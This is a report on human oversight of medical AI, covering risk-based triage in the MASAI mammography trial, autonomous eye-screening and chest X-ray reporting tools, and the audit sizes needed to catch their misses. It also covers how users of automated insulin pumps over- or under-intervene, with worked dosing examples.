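The decision also varies from woman to woman. If a woman's score is high, two radiologists read her images, which come with marks and a warning that cancer is likely. If her score is 7 or less, one radiologist reads them, with no marks and a label that suggests she is healthy. If the AI underestimates her risk, she loses the second reader and the first becomes less suspicious.

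Lång and colleagues reported how many cancers were in each category among the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

These counts strongly support the rule. Single readers found 36 cancers among the 36,815 women with scores from 1 to 9. If a second reader found 10% more cancers, as in the meta-analysis, rereading all those mammograms would find only three or four more. Among the women with a score of 10, the same 10% increase would be about 20 cancers, from fewer than 3,000 extra readings.

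The case depends on the score staying reliable. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian data. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist would read, from 12.9% to 6.5%. A worse update could increase that share even if the hospital kept the same reading policy.

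The score also depends on local equipment and patients. The developers had calibrated Transpara to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but in MASAI it gave that score to only 7.2%. If it had given a tenth of them that score, about 1,500 more women would have had a second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the threshold for Google's mammography AI needed recalibration when researchers ran it at 12 UK sites without letting it affect care. A hospital that uses a score to assign readers should therefore check how many women fall on each side of the threshold, at the start and after every update.

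### When the AI's rating is wrong

MASAI's results seem hard to reconcile with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in that experiment, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on the radiologists' experience, when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

The two studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measured the result across all women, and the AI was right about most of them. Suppose 400 women in each of two groups have cancer, and the AI gives high scores to 300 and low scores to 100. These invented numbers show how a large overall benefit could hide over-reliance:

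| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 300 with high scores | 240 | 279 |
| Found among the 100 with low scores | 56 | 43 |
| Total found | 296 (74%) | 322 (80.5%) |

A trial would correctly report that AI improved sensitivity, even though readers missed 13 more of the cancers that the AI scored low.

The experiment's conditions also differed from MASAI's. In the experiment, wrong suggestions were common, and every suggestion was a specific category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to rate how suspicious a mammogram is. Readers could adopt the suggested category without further work, and a wrong category counted as an error even if it might not have changed the decision to recall. MASAI's radiologists read real patients' mammograms and were supposed to search the images before they saw any marks. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience in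 breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. A programme that let beginners read alone would be closer to the experiment.

Radiologists in the trial often rejected the AI's warnings. Among the first 490 women in the highest 1%, they recalled only 189, despite the instruction to recall unless the finding was obviously false. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the scores and marks had not introduced harmful automation bias. But that rate can reveal only errors of commission, not errors of omission, such as a cancer missed because of a low score.

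The interval-cancer result is more relevant to omissions and is reassuring overall, but the benefit for women with high scores could offset harm to women with low ones. The researchers could test for this because they plan to store the trial's mammograms for reanalysis. They could run the original version of the AI on the standard group's images to identify women who would have received low scores. They could then compare how many cancers two readers found in these women without AI with how many a single reader found in the AI group's low-score women after seeing the score. This would not separate the effect of losing a reader from the effect of showing the score, but women with low scores would experience both.

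Some programmes try to limit automation bias by keeping the AI's findings from radiologists until a consensus meeting. In an earlier Swedish study of 55,581 women, the AI sent high-scoring cases to a meeting where two radiologists could see its findings. According to Hernström and colleagues, that study and a Hungarian one found only 4–5% more cancers than standard double reading. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come partly from showing radiologists the AI's findings as they read, although the studies also used different software. If so, hiding the findings during reading gives up some of the benefit of correct advice in order to protect radiologists from wrong advice.

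### Reading a pile with almost no cancers

MASAI's designers wanted the scores to influence radiologists. They expected a reader who knew that cancer was rare in a pile of mammograms to recall fewer healthy women, and one who knew that it was common to miss fewer cancers. This is reasonable, because the same faint shadow means different things in different piles:

odds of cancer after seeing the shadow = odds before × likelihood ratio

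The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a shadow appears in women with cancer than in women without it. With a ratio of 20 and the detection rates in MASAI, the chance of cancer would be about 60% for a woman with a score of 10, 9% for one with a score of 8 or 9, and 0.4% for one with a score of 1 to 7. It could be right to recall the first woman and not the last.

The calculation assumes that the shadow is new information. If the AI already factored the shadow into its score, a radiologist who combines the two is counting the same evidence twice. If the AI overlooked the shadow, a low score may give little reason to ignore it. The radiologist usually can't tell which has happened.

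People may also search less carefully when they expect to find nothing. A radiologist may move on before noticing a shadow, rather than seeing it and judging it harmless. In Germany, radiologists read mammograms faster when AI had tagged them as normal, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. We can't tell from reading times alone whether those images were easier to read or the radiologists searched less.

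Reading MASAI's single-reading worklist is more like Mackworth's clock test than standard reading is, because detectable cancers appear much less often. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 screening examinations an hour. At that speed, a radiologist would encounter a detectable cancer about once every four hours in standard reading, once every 20 hours in the single-reading worklist, and once every 100 hours among examinations with scores of 1 to 7.

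Laboratory studies of readers often include a much higher share of cancers than screening does. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how breast radiologists respond to a high share of cancers and to AI support. Half of the women in the study set had cancer, about a hundred times the usual share in screening. A hospital should not assume that a catch rate from such a set applies to a worklist with one cancer in a thousand examinations.

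A programme could mix high- and low-scoring mammograms in one worklist and hide the scores until the radiologist has made a first assessment. Radiologists would then encounter cancers more often and not know which images the AI had scored as low risk. But they would also lose the information meant to reduce false positives, and MASAI did not test this arrangement.

### As readers get used to the AI

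In MASAI's interim analysis of about 80,000 women, AI-supported screening had found 20% more cancers than standard reading, and by the end of the trial it had found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more because they saw the results for women they recalled. The researchers had not told the other radiologists about the interim results.

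Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives rough figures for the last 26,000 women. Radiologists found about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 4.6 without it, a difference of more than 50%. But these rates come from only 94 and 59 cancers, so the apparent improvement over the earlier period could easily be due to chance.

Growing trust should also make radiologists more likely to follow wrong scores. Among women with scores in the highest 1%, they recalled 38.6% in the interim data and 38.9% over the whole trial, so by this measure they do not seem to have become more willing to follow the AI's strongest warnings. These rates provide little evidence about low scores, where complacency would be more dangerous.

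The same radiologists read for both groups, so if their unaided reading got worse, the trial could have exaggerated AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues identified this problem in colonoscopy trials. There is no clear sign of it here, since the standard group's rate of 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women matches the programme's usual rate of about five.

Randomisation also meant that the radiologists kept practising without AI throughout the trial, which would not happen if a hospital used AI for every woman. MASAI lasted 20 months, so it cannot show how radiologists would read after five years in which nearly every low score had been correct. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself lead to over-reliance and more harmful automation bias over time.

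### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

If a radiologist finds cancer in only one of 5,000 low-scoring mammograms, a screening programme might reasonably ask whether it needs that radiologist to read them. AI already issues reports without a clinician in some other kinds of imaging. In breast screening, researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which AI alone clears low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the trial's registration on CenterWatch, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, only examinations with a Transpara score above 7 go to radiologists.

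The study included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiology Business's *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that, compared with standard double reading, the strategy cut radiologists' workload by more than 60% and found over 15% more cancers, but raised recalls by around 14%. The extra cancers must have been found on mammograms that radiologists still read, because the AI recalled nobody from the low-risk group.

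The Córdoba researchers assessed each examination under both strategies, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical. This design is good for finding cancers that radiologists would have caught but the AI would have cleared. However, women whom the AI classified as low risk still received standard double reading, so the study did not test a service in which nobody looks at their images.

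According to MASAI's interim data, automatically clearing every examination the AI scored from 1 to 7 would have saved another 30,464 readings, about two-thirds of those that remained in the AI group. It might also have missed six of the 244 cancers. That loss is small compared with the gain from AI support, but a programme could keep the gain and still have one radiologist read the low-scoring examinations.

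Radiologists in MASAI also used information not in the images. Of the 440 recalls among women with scores from 1 to 9, 114 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that let AI clear mammograms alone would need a separate way to send those women to a doctor.

The UK has chosen to have a specialist see every scan in its EDITH trial, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most mammograms. Invitations have started going out, and the trial is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years at 30 sites. The shortage of staff will make it tempting to let AI read some scans alone. More than a fifth of the UK's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, the Royal College of Radiologists told LBC (*NHS invites first women to breast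 cancer screening using AI*).

Checking an AI that cleared mammograms without a radiologist would be slow. The UK screens women every three years, so a missed cancer might not appear until long afterwards. Radiologists could read a random sample of the cleared mammograms sooner, but at MASAI's rate, they would have to read about 5,000 to find one cancer.

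## Eye screening and normal chest X-rays: AI that reports without a clinician

Regulators have let AI issue results without a clinician in two other kinds of imaging. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. ChestLink examines chest X-rays, writes the final report for those it classifies as normal, and removes them from the radiologist's list. People oversee both systems by deciding which patients the AI may assess and by checking results afterwards. These checks seldom happen in time to correct an individual patient's result.

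### Eye screening in a primary care clinic

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. It affects about a third of people with diabetes, and systematic screening prevents 95% of the vision loss, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Many people are not screened because eye specialists are scarce, doctors do not refer them, or they do not go to their appointments.

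With LumineticsCore, a member of the clinic's staff photographs both eyes, and the software gives a result within minutes. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient returns for another test in 12 months.

The FDA authorised the software only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Patients with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision should go straight to a specialist. Clinic staff have to apply these limits, because the software cannot ask about symptoms. They also have to explain that a negative result covers only diabetic retinopathy. A specialist looking at the same photographs might notice signs of glaucoma, which the software does not check for.

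The result depends on the camera operator's photographs, although the operator does not judge whether the patient has the disease. In the trial that led to authorisation, operators had no experience of photographing eyes and received about four hours of training. The software checks the quality of each photograph and prompts the operator to retake it if it is poor. The operator can also widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try again. If the photographs are still inadequate, the software gives no result, and the clinic should refer the patient rather than treat the missing result as negative.

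Goldstein and colleagues (2023) studied how American health systems adopted the software. *Investigation into Application of AI and Telemedicine in Rural Communities* reports that the systems trained operators and other staff, and that the main measure of success was the number of eye examinations per month against a target. That number shows whether staff are using the camera, but not how well. A clinic could also track, for each operator, the share of patients whose photographs the software rejects. A rise for one operator would suggest that she needs more training, while a rise for all operators might mean the lens is dirty.

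### The 2018 trial and later evidence

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the software, led the trial of 900 patients in primary care offices. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports usable photographs for 96.1% of patients, a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. In April 2018, the software became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any medical specialty.

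Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with usable photographs have more than mild retinopathy. At those rates, the software would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 of the other 900, so roughly half of all referrals would be unnecessary. Among patients with a negative result, about one in 64 would have the disease.

The 13 missed patients are tested again a year later. If the software's errors on the two tests were independent, it would miss only one or two of them again. But it could easily miss the same unusual lesion twice, so the real number is probably higher.

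The clinic would learn little about these misses in the meantime. Specialists can tell it about false positives because they examine the patients whom the software refers, but nobody examines the patients with negative results. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes this loss of continual feedback as the drawback of removing the clinician.

Accuracy also depends on how experts define the disease. In a Dutch study described in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, the software's sensitivity was between 79% and 91%, depending on the grading standard.

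Much of the newer evidence concerns rival systems. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AEYE-DS in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients. The research team included employees of the system's maker. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* gives results from two trials of AEYE-DS with handheld cameras, in which sensitivity was about 92–93%, specificity was 89–94%, and more than 99% of patients got a result. These figures are better than LumineticsCore's in 2018, but the comparison is rough because the patients and cameras differed. Trials like these also can't show how often a busy clinic takes poor photographs or how many referred patients see a specialist.

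LumineticsCore's manufacturer has reported that more than 1,000 clinics have the software. Measuring its accuracy in those clinics would require sending a random sample of negative results to specialists.

### How ChestLink decides that an X-ray is normal

LumineticsCore checks for one disease, but a normal chest X-ray report has to rule out many. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, checks for about 75 kinds of finding. To limit errors, it reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest, including many normal ones, for a radiologist.

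Lowering the confidence threshold would save more work by clearing more normal X-rays, but it would also let more abnormal ones through. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays. According to a case study by Oxipit, the software could have reported 15–20% of them with a sensitivity of 99.9%. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each takes three to four minutes to read, so clearing that share would save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year. The hospital is studying whether a slightly lower sensitivity would save much more time.

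The share also depends on the patients. Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%), but this was only 7.8% of all the X-rays because most patients had some abnormality. In a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, the software cleared 36.4% of the normal ones, according to a press release from Oxipit (2022).

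### What ChestLink missed

In the Danish study, three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal. ChestLink detected 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' original reports. This comparison is probably unfair to the radiologists who wrote those reports, because they may have noticed harmless abnormalities and left them out. Radiologists are unlikely to leave out critical abnormalities on purpose, and for those, ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.8% and the original reports' was 93.5%.

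The ten misses look worse as a share of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink would have reported as normal, because one in 13 of those automatic reports would have been wrong. Nine of the missed X-rays had minor findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth belonged to a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, and a CT scan five hours later showed subtle pneumonia, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023).

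A program can therefore have high sensitivity and still have a fairly high error rate among the X-rays it clears. It can also have low sensitivity and a low error rate among cleared X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that sorts normal X-rays from abnormal ones. One of those studies tested a different program on more than a million X-rays in India.

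| | ChestLink, Denmark | Another program, India |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,529 | 1,012,851 |
| Abnormal | 1,100 | 3,033 |
| Cleared by the AI | 130 | 1,010,825 |
| Abnormal among those cleared | 10 (7.7%) | 1,011 (0.1%) |
| Sensitivity | 99.1% | 66.7% |

The Indian program missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only one in 1,000 of its normal reports was wrong, because abnormal X-rays were rare. Auditing only the cleared X-rays would have made the program look very accurate. A hospital also needs to know how many abnormal X-rays the AI passes on to radiologists to estimate what share it misses.

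Researchers at University Hospital Birmingham compared ChestLink with existing reports on 82,761 X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, the software cleared 9,821 as normal. Clinicians had reported abnormalities in 426 of these, and the researchers considered 15 of the 426 clinically significant, or about 0.15% of those cleared.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a second check of 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported found 35 clinically relevant misses, or 0.14%. The similar percentages do not show that the AI is as safe as a radiologist, because ChestLink's figure covers only the X-rays it found easiest, while the radiologists' figure covers all of theirs. But the second check relied on another AI to find discrepancies, so it probably overlooked some of the radiologists'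 errors.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that this kind of AI is ready for clinical practice. But only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective. One of those two was done under real-world conditions, in Moscow, and it had the same lead author as the review. In that study, the AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays as normal without a radiologist, including 290 that were abnormal. The review's table counts all the remaining X-rays as abnormal, with no false positives. That would mean 45% of a general screening population had abnormal X-rays, but the review gives a usual range of 1–20%. If the true share was 10%, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of about 99.5% rather than 99.9%.

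### How many X-rays to audit

Once ChestLink is reporting by itself, a radiologist checks a sample of the X-rays it has cleared. If the hospital audits 5% of them, it can catch at most about 5% of the system's misses, and may correct those weeks late. The hospital audits mainly to check whether the system is still safe enough to use.

Serious misses are rare, so the sample has to be large. If a share p of cleared X-rays contains a serious miss, the number needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

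n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Serious misses among cleared X-rays | X-rays to audit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 130 (the Danish study) | About 390 |
| 0.15% (Birmingham) | About 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

If serious misses were as common as in Birmingham, an audit of 50 X-rays a month would have only a 7% chance of finding one in any month, and about a 59% chance over a year. A year of clean audits would therefore be weak evidence that the system was safe. If an audit of 2,000 X-rays found no serious misses, the hospital could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.15%.

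The hospital would need to audit even more X-rays, around 6,000, for about an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of serious misses had doubled from 0.15% to 0.3%. It would expect nine serious misses at the old rate and 18 at the new one, and could investigate if it found 15 or more. ChestLink could clear just under 15,000 X-rays a year in Birmingham, according to *Dr. Aditya Kale*, Oxipit's interview with the radiologist who led the research there. A smaller hospital might never collect enough X-rays by itself and would have to pool its audits with others.

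These numbers assume that the auditor spots every miss. If she spots 80%, the 2,000 becomes 2,500. Her vigilance is also likely to drop, because she is looking for one serious miss in about 650 X-rays. The Danish pneumonia case shows that a human can miss what the AI misses, since the original radiologist had also reported that X-ray as normal. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) recommends comparing AI output with pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible.

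A hospital can find more misses per hour by checking the X-rays most likely to contain them than by checking a random sample. It could list every patient who had a cleared X-ray followed by a CT scan within a month or a lung cancer diagnosis within a year, and have a radiologist look at the original X-ray again. It would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

A large sample is easiest to collect before the AI works alone. Oxipit describes three stages of deployment. The software first analyses the hospital's old X-rays and reports. It then runs in the background while radiologists continue to read everything, and staff examine any disagreements. In the third stage, it issues reports by itself, with periodic audits. At Birmingham's volume, two months in the background would provide about 2,500 X-rays that the software had cleared and a radiologist had read anyway.

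### Controls that do not require reading each case

A hospital can also monitor ChestLink without anyone reading an X-ray, by tracking how many cases fall on each side of the threshold, as in breast screening, and investigating any sudden change. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to name a person responsible for monitoring, record the version of each program, and watch especially closely after changes to software or scanners. British regulations already require an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation.

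Complaints are a much weaker safeguard. If the AI misses a patient's retinopathy or lung nodule, she feels well and has a reassuring report, so she has no reason to complain. In *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022) point out that patients are the users of autonomous AI and cannot evaluate it as a physician could. They also cite an FDA estimate that people report only 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices.

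They propose regulating autonomous AI somewhat like nurse practitioners, who can work independently in some US states but need an agreement with a physician in others. The FDA would allow only the lowest-risk products to work independently. For other products, one or more trained physicians at the practice would sign a protocol stating how they would oversee the AI and which of its functions were turned on. A regulator could revoke the protocol after complaints or if the AI operated outside it. This would make specific physicians responsible for noticing problems, which is useful when nobody reads each case, but they would still need audit data to do so.

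Somebody also needs the power to switch the system off, and the hospital needs enough staff to read the X-rays if that happens. If Birmingham switched off ChestLink after coming to depend on it, radiologists would have about 1,250 more X-rays to read each month. At Leiden's three to four minutes each, that is 60 to 80 hours of work. A hospital that had given those hours to other tasks might hesitate to switch off a system it suspected was unsafe. Hospitals would be wise to agree in advance on what would trigger a suspension and who would then read the X-rays.

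### Whether to remove the reader

Without AI, some patients would get no reading at all. In the ACCESS trial, which *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also describes, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. Most patients never attend a specialist appointment, so even a test that misses 13% of cases finds far more disease. The argument for ChestLink is similar but weaker. In a post by Oxipit (2025), the company's chief executive cites a Royal College of Radiologists survey in which 33% of UK radiology departments either auto-reported certain studies or did not report them at all because of pressure on capacity. Patients gain much less where a radiologist would have read the X-ray promptly.

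Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* argues that having a clinician verify each output is often a poor safeguard. The AI may bias clinicians and erode their skills, and checking its output may take up the time it was supposed to save. Hardian is a consultancy with Oxipit as a client, but the Danish data give its argument some support. The hospitals' original reports also described at least five of the ten missed X-rays as normal, including the one with pneumonia, so ordinary reading would not have corrected the AI's errors on those five.

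In Birmingham, by contrast, clinicians had reported significant abnormalities in 15 cases that ChestLink classified as normal. Some apparent AI errors there were probably mistakes or overcautious reports by clinicians. Kale says in the interview that disagreement fell from 4% to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed the cases. Reporting without a clinician would therefore miss some abnormalities, though fewer than the initial disagreement suggests.

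Radiologists' organisations mostly object that the evidence is not good enough. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that autonomous AI in radiology needed more rigorous testing and surveillance. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", while accepting that it could play a greater role in time. The College wants stronger evidence when a task is more autonomous, and a review of every significant software change. The objection is fair, because most studies of ChestLink used old X-rays. Running ChestLink in the background at several hospitals for a long period would do much to answer it.

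Another objection is that the software lacks context. In the Danish study, ChestLink did not use a patient's earlier X-rays, while a radiologist can see that a faint spot was absent a year ago. Leiden first tried to automate full reports and gave up because it was too hard to include the clinical context. A hospital could reduce this risk by excluding patients with a history of cancer, but the software would then clear fewer X-rays.

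Kale, who is cautiously in favour of the software, worries that using it across the NHS would multiply any errors. He wants it run in the background before any full deployment, and notes that performance in Birmingham may not carry over to Glasgow. People also disagree more broadly about what happens to radiologists' work when AI takes the easy cases.

Oxipit's chief executive suggests that radiologists could sign the automatic reports, which he considers a small concession. Reading the X-rays before signing would remove most of the time saving, and signing without reading them would be misleading. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) requires a named person to review, verify and approve anything AI contributes to a report, and states that report formats should not imply scrutiny that has not taken place. Writing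 "no radiologist has read this X-ray" on the report would be more honest, and would let the patient's doctor ask for a reading if something seemed wrong.

### Approval and actual use

LumineticsCore has been on the American market since 2018. Its competitors include EyeArt, which received FDA clearance in 2020. Clinics use these systems without a specialist checking the photographs. LumineticsCore's manufacturer has taken on contractual liability for the system's results, which is unusual.

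ChestLink's position is less settled. In 2022 it received a European CE mark as a Class IIb (medium- to high-risk) device, which allows its sale in the European Economic Area. DOTmed, a trade publication, reported that its maker, Oxipit, expected fully autonomous clinical use to begin in early 2023. But Leiden, which began working with Oxipit in 2018, still has a physician validate the results because it understands Dutch law and the EU's AI Act to require this. Oxipit's chief executive acknowledges that UK rules on medical radiation permit autonomous reporting only under certain conditions, such as a radiologist's signature and robust quality assurance. He wrote in 2025 that customers elsewhere were already using the product, some with signatures or disclaimers, but he named no hospital that issued reports without a radiologist.

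The Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, and development of ChestLink continues, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra says part of the price depends on commercial and regulatory milestones, so it evidently did not regard the product's approval and adoption as complete.

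## Automated insulin delivery: users who intervene too much or too late

ChestLink produces a report, but an automated insulin pump delivers treatment, adjusting the dose more than a hundred times a day without anyone's approval. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar). With too little insulin, glucose rises and acids called ketones can build up to dangerous levels (diabetic ketoacidosis). With too much, glucose falls too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. The person overseeing the pump is usually the patient or a parent, who may have to catch a mistake at work, at school or during the night.

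### The control loop and the user's share of the work

A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and sends the readings to an algorithm in the pump or on a phone. The algorithm calculates how much insulin should bring glucose to a target level, and the pump delivers it through an infusion set, a thin tube that ends under the skin. The next readings reflect the result, and the cycle repeats.

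Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues (2020), in *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, compare four commercial systems that adjust background (basal) insulin every 5 to 10 minutes. Medtronic's 670G and 780G respond to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. Control-IQ and CamAPS FX predict future glucose levels. For example, if Control-IQ predicts a level above 180 mg/dL within 30 minutes, it gives 60% of a full correction dose. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

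Safety limits reduce the harm that a faulty sensor or a bad prediction can cause. Each system has a maximum single dose and a maximum 24-hour dose. Control-IQ also has a two-hour maximum, and the 670G limits how long it can stay at its highest or lowest rate.

Automated insulin delivery prevents many episodes of low glucose. *Hypoglycaemia incidence and recovery during home use of hybrid closed‐loop insulin delivery* reported 377 episodes in adults during automated delivery and 662 during control periods. But these systems are "hybrid", meaning they still depend on the user for several tasks.

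| Situation | What the user should do | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Meal | Count the carbohydrate and take a dose (a bolus) before eating | Glucose rises faster than the pump can respond |
| Exercise | Raise the target about 90 minutes beforehand, and eat small amounts as needed | A large snack raises glucose, the pump adds insulin, and exercise then drives glucose too low |
| Infusion set in use for two or three days | Replace it in a new place | The body absorbs insulin erratically |
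| Pump off the body for over 15 minutes | Suspend delivery | The algorithm counts insulin that never reached the body |
| High glucose with ketones | Switch to manual control, and inject insulin with a pen if the infusion set may have failed | The pump keeps raising a dose that may not be getting in |

### Correcting what the pump is already correcting

Insulin under the skin takes hours to have its full effect, so glucose can stay high long after the pump has given enough. A worried user may then add a correction. Boughton and colleagues warn that manual corrections on top of the algorithm's dose are likely to cause hypoglycaemia. A pump's dose calculator typically uses a formula like this:

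correction dose = (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ fall in glucose per unit of insulin − insulin still active

Some bolus calculators count earlier boluses as active insulin but not the insulin the algorithm has added. Suppose one unit lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL and her target is 110 mg/dL. After lunch her glucose levels off at 250 mg/dL, so she needs (250 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.8 extra units.

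| Time | Glucose | What happens | Extra insulin in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 250 | The algorithm has already added 1.4 units | 1.4 |
| 2:05 | 250 | The calculator ignores those units, and she takes the 2.8 it suggests | 4.2 |
| 2:45 | 240 | She enters 15 g of carbohydrate that she has not eaten, and the pump gives 1.5 units | 5.7 |
| 3:00–5:00 | Falling | The pump stops basal insulin for two hours, withholding 2 units | 3.7 |
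| Later | 65 | The remaining insulin takes effect | 3.7 |

The pump could probably have offset the 2:05 correction by withholding 1.4 units of basal insulin. It could not offset both, because it cannot remove insulin already in the body. The false carbohydrate entry may also delay the shutdown, since the algorithm predicts a rise in glucose that never comes. If the pump stopped half an hour later, her glucose would fall to about 40.

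An insulin user who overrides the system and takes too much insulin has to eat to bring their blood sugar back up, whereas a doctor who overrides a correct diagnosis can often change their mind when the next test comes back.

Users sometimes have good reasons to intervene. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a woman using AndroidAPS, an open-source system, described entering "fake carbs" to make it dose more aggressively after changing her settings had not worked. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that safety limits can stop an algorithm from giving enough insulin during illness, growth spurts or the days before a period. The limits protect users from excessive doses, but users then have to correct by hand, which leaves them with some of the hardest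 dosing decisions.

It is hard to tell how often people intervene too much. Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes at a large academic health system. Of those with automated pumps, 17% said they often or always overcorrected high glucose in response to alerts, compared with 20% of those with only a sensor. The difference was not significant after adjustment, so the survey provides no evidence that automation makes overcorrection more common. However, only 18% of the people invited responded, and people may not recognise their own overcorrections.

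Overcorrection of low glucose was more common with automation, at 34% compared with 26%. This may be because an automated pump has usually cut its insulin well before glucose gets low. Boughton and colleagues suggest that as little as 4 g of carbohydrate may then be enough to treat a mild low. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a British guideline, recommends 15 g for people on insulin pumps. Someone who eats 15 g out of habit could send her glucose too high, and the algorithm would respond with more insulin.

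Frequent dosing does not by itself mean that a user intervenes too much. In *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed‐loop*, users with well-controlled diabetes took more boluses than others, and taking more boluses was not associated with more time below the target range. *Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults* found that 780G users with the tightest control got a larger share of their bolus insulin from doses they started themselves. People who bolus often may just be more careful in general. The purpose of a dose also matters, because a meal dose gives the algorithm information it lacks, while a correction usually responds to a sensor reading the algorithm has already used.

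### Missed meals, late meals and ignored alarms

An algorithm that corrects high glucose also makes a forgotten meal dose less noticeable. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* (Royston, Ware and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 young people who started automated delivery soon after diagnosis, at an average age of 12.

| | First 3 months | Months 42–48 |
|---|---|---|
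| Meal boluses per day | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Carbohydrate entered per day | 236 g | 184 g |
| Share of insulin given as meal boluses | 58% | 34% |
| Other manual boluses, units per day | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Time in the target range | 81% | 65% |

Royston and colleagues conclude that the young people missed some meal doses and took too little insulin for others, and that the algorithm partly made up the difference. The rise in other manual boluses suggests they were also correcting high glucose more often afterwards. This pattern is consistent with complacency, but the analysis had no comparison group without automation, so it cannot separate complacency from other changes over the same period. People with newly diagnosed type 1 diabetes gradually lose their remaining ability to make insulin, puberty makes insulin less effective, and teenagers take over tasks from their parents.

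*Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* provides a smaller piece of evidence that users seem to do slightly less when the pump does more. When young 780G users switched to more aggressive settings, automatic corrections increased and the number of meals they entered fell from 4.15 to 3.82 a day. Their total insulin did not change significantly, so the pump took over some of the dosing.

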